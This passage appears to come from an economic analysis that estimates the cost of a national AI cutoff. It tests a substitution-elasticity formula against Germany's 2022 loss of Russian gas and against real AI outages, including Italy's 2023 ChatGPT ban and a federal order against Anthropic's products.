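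Adoption rates do not show how much work would stop. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had taken part in its training programme found that 86 percent used AI, but only 18 percent of those had fully integrated it into core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

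Large companies with substantial AI bills may not be very dependent on AI either. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), Anthropic said that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over a year. A company with billions in revenue may spend that much on a single team's experiment.

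The executives' answers also help rule out some values of e. Suppose AI's share is 0.4 percent and half the services stop. At e = 2 the loss is 0.2 percent of output, and at e = 0.5 it is 0.4 percent. At e = 0.1 it is nearly 12 percent, which is very hard to reconcile with most executives' reports of no effect on productivity. Firms that had gained almost nothing from AI would lose almost nothing by working without it, apart from the trouble of changing back. But the survey dates from early 2026, and Anthropic's revenue has grown several times over since. Even if e = 0.1 is far too pessimistic for the whole economy over a year, it may be realistic for a few firms in the first week.

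### How easily users could switch

Losing one company's models is very different from losing AI altogether. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry mostly compete to supply similar things, whereas whole industries tend to depend on each other's products. If one bakery closes, its customers can go to another, but if every flour mill closes, all the bakeries run out of flour. An elasticity of 2 or more may therefore be reasonable for a cutoff that stops only one AI provider. Anthropic warned investors that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

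Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 0.2 percent of American GDP. With e = 2, losing all of Anthropic's services would cost the United States about 0.4 percent of output, even if every customer were American. This assumes that competitors could serve the customers who switched.

One customer can switch easily because competitors have room for one more, but they might not have room for a hundred thousand in the same week. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing power under long contracts, which suggests that little capacity is idle. How many customers could switch also depends on what the minister cuts. If she bans a model but leaves the data centres running, competitors could rent the machines. If she disconnects the electricity, that capacity disappears just as customers need it.

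For AI as a whole, evidence from other industries points to lower elasticities of substitution. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies in which the elasticity between the materials and services that firms buy was well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, over a business cycle. But those studies mostly concern inputs that firms have used for decades. Many AI users did the work another way until recently, so they may find it easier to go back.

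Asking users how easily they could replace the AI tends to give too low an elasticity of substitution. A hospital's IT manager may be right that nothing can replace the model on her wards, but her patients can go to a hospital that uses a different one. Moll and colleagues argue that the elasticity is larger for a whole economy than for a single production process, because customers can change suppliers and firms can buy goods they no longer make. They suspect many industrialists honestly generalize from their own factories to the whole economy, though they also mention lobbying.

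When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed small firms, 78 percent of those using AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). A firm could give that answer whether it stood to lose a tenth of a percent of its sales or half. The minister would learn more by asking each firm what it would use instead on the first morning, and how much less it would get done.

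### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that users can give up their least valuable uses first, which an actual cutoff may prevent. If the minister disconnects a data centre that serves hospitals while another keeps serving advertisers, her country loses half its AI services but much more than half their value. If she can't control who loses the service, she should treat the formula's estimate as too low.

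It also doesn't account for time, although elasticities usually rise as time passes. Suppose AI's share is 5 percent and half the services stop for a year. If e is 0.1 in the first month, 0.5 for the next five months and 2 after that, output falls by 30.5 percent in the first period, 4.8 percent in the second and 2.9 percent in the third. The average loss over the year is about 6 percent. Using only e = 2 would give less than half that loss, while using only e = 0.1 would give about five times as much.

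Losses can also spread between sectors. If banks lose the model that screens card payments, they may block more genuine purchases to be safe. A florist who has never used AI then loses sales, and so does the grower who supplies her. The formula represents the country as one large firm, so it can't show how far these losses would spread. They could stop early if customers pay in cash or the bank has an older screening program. Moll and colleagues stress that firms at every step of a supply chain may find substitutes, including finished goods from abroad. For example, a software company could buy code from a country where the model still works.

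Demand can fall as well. A firm that can't deliver its software may stop paying its contractors, who then spend less in shops that have nothing to do with AI. The formula measures only what the economy can still produce, and people may buy even less than that. Moll and colleagues left this effect out of their original calculations on German gas and added a safety margin to allow for it. The central bank could offset some of the fall by cutting interest rates, though this would take time.

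A long cutoff could also stop investment in AI. Anthropic had committed to spend $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, according to NDTV Profit. That is about as much as its customers were then paying it in a year. If a sender froze the company's accounts, the builders and chip makers expecting this money could lose as much revenue as Anthropic.

Investors in other AI companies might also hold back. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expects American growth to depend increasingly on a boom in capital spending driven partly by AI, according to *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). But adding the cancelled orders to the lost services would overstate the cost at home. Much of the equipment is imported, so part of the loss falls on other countries, and electricians who would have wired a data centre can eventually work on other projects.

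An average also doesn't show which firms bear the loss, and the same national loss could provoke quite different protests depending on who does. If a cutoff costs the country 1 percent of its output and a tenth of its firms bear the whole loss, each of them loses 10 percent on average. The Census figures give some idea of which sectors are exposed. In the survey ending on 4 October, 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, a little above the national rate. But nursing and residential care facilities used it about half as often as doctors' offices and other outpatient services, as Kent Applied notes.

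### Multiplying one day by 365

After an outage, someone usually estimates what a day without the service cost. Multiplying that figure by 365 may give a misleading estimate of the cost of a year-long cutoff.

Suppose a country produces 1 billion euros' worth of goods and services a day, and loses 30 million on the first day of a cutoff. If the loss stays at 30 million a day for four weeks, falls to 12 million for the next two months as firms sign up with other suppliers, and then settles at 3 million, the total for the year is about 2.4 billion. Multiplying the first day's loss by 365 would give almost 11 billion, or 3 percent of a year's output, which is more than four times as much.

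Scaling up the cost of a short outage can also underestimate the cost of a long one. During a one-day outage, a hospital can leave routine scans until the next morning, so it loses very little. In a month-long cutoff, the backlog keeps growing, and some patients who could have waited a day become seriously ill. If the first day costs 2 million euros because nearly everybody postpones their work, multiplying by 365 gives 730 million euros for a year. The true figure could be far higher if nobody can do the postponed work later.

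It therefore helps to estimate the cost separately for the first day, the first month and the rest of the year. For each period, the minister's analysts should ask how much work people can still postpone and how many people have found a substitute. They can then add up the costs, using different values of e to give a low and a high total. A single figure such as "11 billion euros" would look more precise, but it would depend mostly on what somebody assumed about the second day.

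## Checking the method against Germany's loss of Russian gas

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, economists had to estimate quickly what Germany would lose if Russian gas stopped. Some used the formulas from the previous section, and others predicted losses several times as large. The gas did stop within six months, so we can compare their figures with what happened.

### Who cut off whom

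Russia supplied 55 percent of Germany's gas in 2020 and slightly less, though still more than half, in 2021. Gas provided 27 percent of the energy Germany used that year. It came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), the form in which ships carry it.

Russia began holding back gas in 2021, before the war. The state-controlled exporter Gazprom kept its German storage sites almost empty, and Russia withheld nearly 20 percent of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe, according to Moll and colleagues. The wholesale gas price rose from under 20 euros per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to nearly 150 in December.

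After the invasion, the EU could have become the sender by refusing to buy Russian fuel. It banned Russian coal from August 2022 and most Russian crude oil from December, but it left gas out of its sanctions and kept buying it, though gas would have been the hardest of the three to replace. Coal and oil mostly travel by ship, so European buyers could get them elsewhere.

Russia then cut off the gas itself. On 31 March, President Vladimir Putin decreed that foreign buyers must pay for gas in roubles, and Gazprom stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent, then later to 20 percent, and on 31 August to zero. Explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later. Russia was now the sender and Germany one of its targets, so the sender cost was the sales Russia lost.

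Germany's loss when Russia cut off its gas is still a fair guide to what Germany would have lost by imposing an embargo itself, because an embargo would have removed the same gas. The economists who made the first forecast deliberately estimated the effect of a cutoff by either side. The main difference is that an embargo might have begun in April, five months before Russia closed the pipeline.

### The forecasts of spring 2022

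Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues, including Moll, Schularick and Baqaee, published *What If?* on 7 March 2022, after ten days' work. They predicted that losing Russian gas would leave Germany's output 1 to 3 percent lower in the first year than if the gas had kept flowing.

Many Germans feared a chain reaction in which a lack of gas would stop the glassworks, then the makers of medicine bottles, and eventually hospital treatment. The economists used a model of 40 countries and 30 industries to follow a shortage along such chains. They also estimated the loss with a much simpler calculation, multiplying the fall in gas imports by gas's average share of national spending before and after the price rise. If imports fall by 30 percent and gas goes from 1.2 percent of spending to 4.8 percent, the average share is 3 percent and the loss is about 1 percent.

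The largest loss in the paper was 2.3 percent, which they rounded up to 3 to be safe. (The previous section's formula also gives 2.3 percent for a 30 percent cut, if gas has a share of 1 percent and an elasticity of substitution of 0.1.)

Other forecasts predicted much larger losses. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, predicted a loss of about 5 percent, and the IMK, a research institute financed largely by trade unions, predicted 6 percent. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, estimated a loss of up to 12 percent in a study that the trade union federation paid for. The consultancy Prognos estimated 12.7 percent in a study for a business association.

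These figures don't all measure the same thing. The Bundesbank's 5 percent is a loss over a whole year. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, gives the bank's forecast as 9 percent because he uses the gap in a single quarter more than a year after the invasion. He also points out that his own 12 percent was for a worst case in which Germany ran short of gas. A minister who receives two very different forecasts should check whether they cover the same period and size of cut before concluding that the forecasters disagree.

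Business leaders were even more alarmed. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Michael Hüther, who ran an industry-financed institute, warned of up to three million more unemployed. On television, Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work. He said everyone he knew in business was sure whole branches of industry would shut down.

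In May, Jörg Kukies, a senior economic official in Scholz's office, said that nobody could ever determine whether the loss would be 2 percent or 10, and Germany went on buying Russian gas. Moll and colleagues argue that the lobby-funded studies served to widen the range of forecasts enough for the government to ignore them all. Two of the three had signed the lowest forecast, so they aren't neutral. But most of the European academic economists who answered a survey that April also expected a loss of no more than 5 percent.

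### How Germany got through the winter

From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany received less Russian gas than in the same months of earlier years, and the shortfall equalled 41 percent of its former consumption. Extra imports from other countries equalled 33 percent of former consumption, and Germans used 20 percent less gas. These add up to more than the shortfall because Germany also stored extra gas. Nearly half of the extra imports came from Norway. Most of the rest was liquefied natural gas, which arrived largely through Belgian, Dutch and French terminals because Germany's first terminal did not open until 17 December 2022.

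Germany's neighbours took on some of the adjustment. The economist James Hamilton, commenting on the paper by Moll and colleagues, noted that German pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month but net imports by only about 2 billion. Germany had been passing much of its gas on to other countries and now passed on less. Gas use across the EU fell by 18 percent. Europeans also outbid buyers elsewhere for LNG, so part of the cost of Russia's cut fell on countries outside the dispute.

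German industry used 26 percent less gas, and households and small businesses 17 percent less. Hamilton suspects that many people turned down the heating out of a sense of duty towards Ukraine. A minister in a licensing dispute with an AI company probably couldn't count on a similar sense of duty to reduce AI use.

German output grew by 1.9 percent in 2022. It fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and by 0.03 percent in the first quarter of 2023, then stayed almost flat for the next two quarters, according to the figures available in October 2023. Industry's gas use fell by about 26 percent, and its production should have fallen by about as much if it had been unable to replace any gas, but production declined only slightly.

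Production in the industries that use the most energy, such as chemicals, metals, paper and glass, fell by nearly 20 percent. Most of their customers kept working, in many cases by importing what German factories no longer made. BASF drastically cut production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas, at its main site in Ludwigshafen. It brought in ammonia from its plants abroad, including those in the United States, where gas was much cheaper. Although BASF's chief had feared for the entire economy, the company told investors in July 2022 that Ludwigshafen could run on half its maximum gas demand.

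Such imports were possible because goods that take a lot of gas to make are easy to trade. About 300 products account for some 90 percent of the gas that German industry uses, according to a study that Moll and colleagues cite, and firms trade most of them on the world market.

The share of gas in German spending rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent at its peak, much as the simple calculation had assumed. But the calculation also assumed a 30 percent cut in gas use, and Germans used only 20 percent less. With the actual figures, the average-share method gives a loss of about half a percent. The winter therefore tested the method on a milder shortage than either side had in mind. The outcome is strong evidence against the idea that industry shrinks in proportion to its gas, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if stored gas had run out in January, the case Krebs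 had modelled.

### Wages, weather and months of warning

Output barely fell, but Krebs objects that it should have risen. Germany was recovering from the pandemic, and in the spring of 2022 its leading economic research institutes expected strong growth. In the year from April 2022, output was 4.3 percent below their forecast. By the same measure, Germany lost 2.5 percent in the pandemic year of 2020 and 5.8 percent in the financial crisis.

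Comparing with a forecast is the right approach, since the cost of a cutoff is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. But the 4.3 percent includes everything the institutes failed to foresee that year, such as higher interest rates and uncertainty about the war, so it is closer to the cost of the whole crisis than to the cost of the missing gas. Some of it probably does come from gas, through the fall in consumer spending that the 2022 forecast left out. Moll and colleagues say this omission was probably the biggest gap in the original analysis.

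Wages did worse than output, falling by 4 percent after inflation in 2022, the largest fall since records began in 1950. Germany's net bill for imported energy nearly doubled, from 70 billion to 137 billion euros, which cost it about 2 percent of its national income. GDP measures what a country produces, so it doesn't fall when the country has to trade more of its production for the same fuel. Bachmann and colleagues had allowed for this by also estimating the fall in national spending. But a national total doesn't show that workers lost more than the owners of firms, so a minister who correctly predicted a 1 percent loss of output could still face voters whose pay had fallen by 4 percent.

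Krebs also doubts that industry found many substitutes. He cites an analysis by the research institutes that attributes two-thirds of industry's gas savings to lower production and only a third to other fuels and greater efficiency. Part of this dispute is over what counts as substitution. When BASF makes less ammonia in Germany and imports it from America, one economist can call that lower production, because its workers in Ludwigshafen have less to do, and another can call it substitution, because its customers still get their ammonia.

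Some of that work hasn't come back. In February 2023, BASF announced that it would permanently close one of its two ammonia plants in Ludwigshafen. The German economy shrank slightly in 2023 and again in 2024. Moll and colleagues accept that energy-intensive industries were hit hard, but reply that these make up only about a sixth of German industrial production and that their losses didn't spread to the rest. It is hard to say how much of the later weakness is due to gas. Hamilton notes that German output had hardly grown since 2019, well before the cutoff.

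A mild winter is the best-known explanation for Germany's escape, but estimates of its effect depend on the baseline. The research institutes compare 2022 with 2021, the coldest year since 2013, and attribute 6 of the 17 percentage points by which gas use fell to warmer weather. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13 percent of the savings to it because they compare 2022 with the long-term trend, which it exceeded only slightly. They add that Europe also had bad luck. Faults closed French nuclear reactors, drought reduced hydropower, and a fire shut one of the world's largest LNG plants, in Texas, from June until the following February.

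Germany also had the summer to fill its gas storage, and an immediate embargo would have made that harder. Moll and colleagues calculate the effect of a stop in Russian gas on 1 April. Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August, and had about 160 terawatt-hours in storage at the end of the winter. Without those imports it would have had about 60, or a quarter of its storage capacity.

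This calculation shows there would have been enough gas, but it leaves out the price. Krebs thinks an embargo would most likely have pushed the price above 300 euros per megawatt-hour by May and kept it there until winter. Moll and colleagues concede that stopping the gas earlier would probably have cost more. On their figures, Germany could have survived imposing an embargo in April, though perhaps at a noticeably higher cost than it paid when Russia cut it off in September.

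Critics also point to the subsidies. In September 2022 the government announced up to 200 billion euros to protect households and firms from energy prices. Such payments can prevent a slump in spending, but they don't make imported gas cheaper for the country, and taxpayers eventually have to cover them. Moll and colleagues defend how Germany paid out the gas subsidies, because people still had a reason to save gas.

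In one example, a household used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year at 5 cents each, for 500 euros. At 25 cents, the same gas costs 2,500 euros. The German scheme would give the household a credit of 1,040 euros, based on its past use. The credit stays the same if the household burns less, so each kilowatt-hour it cuts still saves it 25 cents. If the government had capped the price at 12 cents instead, each kilowatt-hour cut would have saved only 12 cents.

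### What the cut cost Russia

At first, Russia gained from the shortage. Gazprom made a record profit in the first half of 2022, because higher prices more than made up for smaller deliveries. Russia's export revenue for the whole year was also a record.

EU imports of Russian gas fell by 75 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU gives final approval to ban on Russian gas by 2027*. Gazprom lost 629 billion roubles in 2023, its first annual loss since 1999, but returned to profit the next year. The west Siberian fields that used to supply Europe have no pipeline to China, so Gazprom can't simply sell that gas to someone else.

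The gas cutoff hurt Germany early and Russia later. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Germany's sensitivity was high, but its vulnerability turned out to be lower, because it found other suppliers within a year. The cutoff did Russia little harm in the first months, but Russia then lost most of its best market. An AI company that suspended service to a whole country might likewise lose little revenue in the first month, but many customers might never return.

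### The EU's own ban

The EU has since moved to cut off Russian gas itself. In January 2026 its governments approved a law that bans imports in stages (The Brussels Times, *EU takes next step towards ending natural gas imports from Russia*). Short-term contracts for LNG became illegal on 25 April 2026, and those for pipeline gas on 17 June. Long-term LNG contracts follow on 1 January 2027, and long-term pipeline contracts on 30 September 2027. A country whose storage is too low can have another month for pipeline gas. If a shortage seriously threatens a member state, the ban can be suspended for up to four weeks (The Brussels Times, *Belgium under pressure as EU gives final green light*).

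By late November 2026, Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen from 45 percent to about 10 percent, according to Világgazdaság's *Kimondta az uniós biztos* (2026). But European companies were still using their long-term contracts while they could. Imports of Russian LNG rose by 9 percent in the first nine months of the year, according to TRT Haber's *AB'nin Rus gazından çıkış sürecinde ABD'ye bağımlılık riski büyüyor*. The EU had already spent 8.7 billion euros on LNG from the Russian Arctic in 2026, according to Euronews' *EU's Russian LNG bill hits €8.7 billion as import ban looms* (2026).

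The next stage, a ban on Russian LNG, comes at a bad time for Europe because the war in Iran has disrupted energy markets. In late October the European gas price briefly passed 100 euros per megawatt-hour, its highest level in four years, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kurz vor Russland-LNG-Verbot*. The ban may hurt Russia less than the loss of its pipeline sales did, because tankers can take LNG to other buyers. About 80 percent of the LNG from Yamal, a large Arctic project, goes to Europe, but its producer Novatek plans to send much of it to China instead.

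Europe is also replacing its dependence on Russian gas with dependence on American gas. The United States has supplied 62 percent of the EU's LNG so far in 2026. An analyst quoted by TRT Haber says that share could rise to about 75 percent in 2027 if American gas replaces all the Russian LNG.

Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, says the EU's ban on Russian gas will stay even if Russia and Ukraine make peace. The EU has to renew its sanctions every six months, but the ban is ordinary law and doesn't expire. Companies had 20 months to find other gas, from the law's approval to its last main deadline. That notice makes the cutoff cheaper for Europe, but it also lets Russia keep selling gas in the meantime.

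### Where AI differs from gas

Germany's experience suggests a starting point for estimating the loss from an AI cutoff. With elasticities of 0.1 and 0.05, the formula gives losses of 0.7 and 2.7 percent of output from using 20 percent less gas, close to the range forecast in 2022. Suppose a country spends 0.4 percent of its GDP on AI, and AI is as hard to replace as gas. Losing a fifth of its AI would cost the country between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of output. The minister would need to adjust this estimate because AI differs from gas in several ways, most of which would make a cutoff harder to bear.

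The most important difference is probably speed. Germany had eleven weeks between the first reduction in Nord Stream's flow and the last, and deliveries to Europe had been falling for a year before that. Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 within hours of the American order in June 2026. The German figures are therefore evidence of how well people adapt over months, and the minister shouldn't use them to estimate the cost of the first week.

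For the first week of an AI cutoff, a power failure may be a better comparison than Germany's loss of gas. Krebs quotes a speech by the economist Larry Summers about a country that loses 80 percent of its electricity. Summers imagined economists explaining that the damage couldn't exceed 3 percent, because electricity was only 4 percent of the economy. He was mocking the simple rule for small cuts, and the formula for larger cuts would give a much bigger loss. But even that formula assumes people have had time to rearrange their work.

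Storage also made the loss of gas easier to bear. Germany can store about a quarter of the gas it uses in a year, but a hospital can't have AI sort scans before they are taken. Some of what AI produces does last, such as software, which keeps running after the model that wrote it is gone. A hospital could also keep a copy of an openly available model on its own machines. Unlike stored gas, the copy wouldn't run out, but it would still need electricity, so it wouldn't help if the minister had cut off the building's power.

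The seasons helped Germany too. Gas demand is about three times as high in winter as in summer, so an embargo in April would have left half a year to prepare for the cold. Hospitals and banks need AI all year round, to read scans and check card payments. An accounting firm may need it less in some months, but the minister will struggle to find a cutoff date that suits the whole country. On the other hand, a cold January won't suddenly increase demand for AI, as it can for gas.

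A country should be able to replace one company's AI model faster than Germany replaced Russian gas, as long as competitors have spare computing power. Germany needed ships, terminals and Norwegian wells, while a software firm can connect to a competitor's model over the internet in an afternoon. Checking that the new model works equally well may take longer, because two models can sort the same medical scans differently, whereas Norwegian gas burns like Russian gas. A hospital may also need approval before it switches.

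Users can also import some of the work, as BASF imported ammonia. This suits work that can wait, such as translating a manual or writing software. It is much less useful for approving card payments, which a bank has to do within seconds, unless the law lets a foreign service see the bank's data.

Prices helped move gas to the users who needed it most. As gas became more expensive, some factories stopped making products they could import, which left more gas for others. Many AI customers, however, pay a fixed monthly subscription. If capacity suddenly shrank, their providers would probably slow the service or limit how often customers could use it, and hospitals might wait in the same queue as less urgent users. Providers that charge for each request could raise their prices instead, and hospitals could outbid less urgent users if they had the budget. A government could give hospitals a fixed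 payment based on past use, as Germany did with gas, so that they could afford the higher price but would still have a reason to use less.

Lost skills are the difference between the two cases that is most likely to grow. The gas cutoff didn't require anybody to relearn a trade. A glassmaker who switched a furnace from gas to oil had to alter the equipment but still knew how to make glass. Many people who use AI still remember how they worked before, so a cutoff would be easier to bear now than later. A hospital that has gone ten years without training anyone to sort scans by hand can't buy that experience abroad, as Germany bought gas from Norway.

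## Checking the method against real losses of AI services

Real losses of AI services are a better guide to the first days of a cutoff than the German gas case. Since 2023, people have lost these services for anywhere from minutes to months because of breakdowns, a regulator's order in Italy, and a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers. In almost every case, they lost one provider while its competitors kept working.

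### Outages of a few hours

Ookla, which runs the fault-reporting website Downdetector, counted the days on which American users had major trouble with the leading AI services. It found six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). A day counted if users filed more than ten times as many reports about a service as usual. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

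These are counts of complaints, and a short failure at ten in the morning may produce more of them than a long one at night. People who have built their working day around a model also have more reason to complain than people who are trying it out. *AIDA* (Wu 2026), which relies mainly on the providers' own status pages, records 303 failures at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI since January 2025 that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day. Anthropic's averaged just under three hours and OpenAI's about five, so developers lost roughly the same total time with each. Wu's records cover a longer period than Ookla's and different products. Still, a minister who judged by complaints rather than hours lost would think Claude far less reliable than ChatGPT.

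In November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook email, its Teams chat and meeting program and its AI assistant Copilot all had an outage, one of the largest such failures. Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated that it cost employers and users roughly $7 billion worldwide, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). The outage affected about 420 million people, so it cost about $17 per person. The group estimates that the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada cost nearly $10.7 billion after adjusting for inflation. That blackout affected about 50 million people, so it cost more than $200 per person.

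Most of the $7 billion probably came from the loss of email and meetings. CBS News gives no separate figure for Copilot and doesn't explain how the group reached its total. Estimates of this kind often multiply the number of people affected by the hours each person lost and by an hourly wage. This counts delayed work, such as an email sent a few hours late, as work that was never done.

Researchers can avoid guessing at lost hours if they can see what people did. Three researchers at Singapore Management University studied eight ChatGPT outages, lasting between 18 minutes and four hours, that fell within American stock market hours between February and August 2023. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that share trading fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level. The fall did not begin until about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT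 to digest information and not to place orders. It was sharper for companies that had published news that day. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, finds that trading by small investors fell by about 6 percent.

Ten percent is a surprisingly large effect for a chatbot that was less than a year old, though the Singapore researchers did check news reports for other services that failed at the same times. The effect is also hard to turn into a cost, because the loss depends on what was delayed. An investor who buys shares two hours late usually loses very little, but a hospital that sorts a scan two hours late may lose a good deal.

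Wu's own experiment is more useful for judging how work recovers. He studied people who write automatic trading programs for Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone can read, and Ethereum's records every new program and trade, so Wu could see whether people kept releasing programs while OpenAI's or Anthropic's service was down, and whether the programs they had already released kept trading.

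After an eight-hour failure, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of normal that day. It was 82 percent of normal one day later, 66 percent two days later and 123 percent three days later, though the figures for one and three days later could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15 percent lower, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31 percent. Programs already in use continued most kinds of trading as before. The exception was forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which were well below normal during outages for reasons Wu says he can't explain.

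In the formula's worst case, where users can replace none of the AI they lose, output falls in proportion to the loss. Eight hours is a third of a day, so the worst case predicts about the observed fall of a third. The match is partly luck, since few developers work around the clock and Wu can't tell which of them used the provider that failed. But it suggests that few developers who depended on that provider found a substitute on the first day, even when its main competitor was working.

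Many users may not have looked for another service. A developer has little reason to set one up if the usual service will probably be back by the evening, but would have much more reason to switch under a minister's order with no end date. Short outages therefore tend to make users look less able to adapt than they would be in a long cutoff. They also make the loss look smaller, since people can catch up on their work afterwards.

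### Four days without any language model

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked heavy users in South Korea to give up every language model for four working days. Ten kept to it. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer, a private English teacher and a DJ. They filled in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model.

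They mostly describe delays. They misjudged how long jobs would take, and the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked late. One graduate student said afterwards that she had been putting tasks off and could now start them. Others lowered their standards, for example by sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had been avoiding for fear of being a nuisance, and two found their colleagues more helpful than the model.

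Nobody measured how much work the ten participants got done, and they knew the models would be back on the fifth day, so they could easily postpone work. One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. So the study may have missed the tasks for which people depended most on the models.

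An official count would overlook the cost of lower standards. If a hospital's staff discharge as many patients as before but write shorter discharge letters, its figures look normal until a family doctor misreads one. The minister's analysts should ask which checks people dropped as well as which tasks.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke European privacy law and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy, then let them back in on 28 April after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The order came as a surprise, so Italian users had no time to prepare. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, soon complained that Italy would fall behind other European countries.

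ChatGPT was only four months old and ran on models much weaker than today's, so few companies could have come to rely on it. Any effect on Italy's economy would have been small, so researchers had to look for it in narrow groups of people.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied the ban's effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a draft they finished while the ban was still in force. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The site records the time of every change to a public project. They compared about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

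"Output" here means releases, the finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to download. The chance that a developer would publish a release on a given day was about 2.4 percent, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. For the same developers, there was no significant effect on broader measures of activity, such as the number of code changes they made.

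They have since replaced the draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They now find no significant overall effect on output. Experienced developers closed slightly fewer issues, the bug reports and requests that users file. Less experienced developers, meaning those with accounts from 2017 or later, did better. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

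Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners bad code that they couldn't recognize as bad. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and users missed the errors 39 percent of the time. Their explanation is plausible for early 2023, but it is a poor reason to expect beginners to benefit from a cutoff in 2026, when the models write most of the code at some of the companies that make them.

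*Beyond Code* (2025) studies the same ban and finds nearly the opposite. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, while more experienced users showed no significant change. The two results may differ because Kreitmeir and Raschky looked only at the first four working days after the ban. But ChatGPT's absence alone can't easily explain a loss that continued for weeks after it returned. The novices may have lost momentum on their projects, or something else may have changed in Italy that spring.

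Both studies probably understate what a stricter ban would do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the ban was short, that not every developer used ChatGPT, and that some may have got round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs of this. On the first working day after the ban, VPN searches in Italy were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than they would have expected without it. Use of Tor bridges, which hide an internet connection and are hard for firewalls to detect, was about 9 percent higher that week. Many employers forbid such tools on office computers, so a freelancer could evade the ban more easily than a bank clerk.

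Italians could also use other AI tools, though perhaps fewer than Kreitmeir and Raschky think. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard as an alternative, but Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, note that Bard did not reach the European Union until July.

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of Italian companies with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. They sorted the Italian companies by exposure, meaning how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or speed up. Over the four weeks of the ban, the more exposed Italian firms lost about 9 percent of their value relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and younger firms did worst.

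A 9 percent gap is too large to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. A share price reflects many years of expected profits. If investors value a firm at 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit should reduce that value by only about half a percent. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of stricter AI rules in Italy. That would fit the finding that exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The result also doesn't measure any loss to Italy as a whole. Bertomeu and colleagues report in a footnote that the total value of the Italian stock market did not change significantly. One possible reason they give is that the ban protected large listed companies from smaller rivals.

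The version published in an academic journal two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts, and its abstract doesn't mention the fall in exposed firms' shares. It reports that analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who followed the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. This is better evidence of lost work than the share prices, because it compares people who did the same job with and without ChatGPT.

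### The Pentagon's seven months

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain but allowed six months to move its work to another provider, according to *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* by Judson, Wingrove and Eastland.

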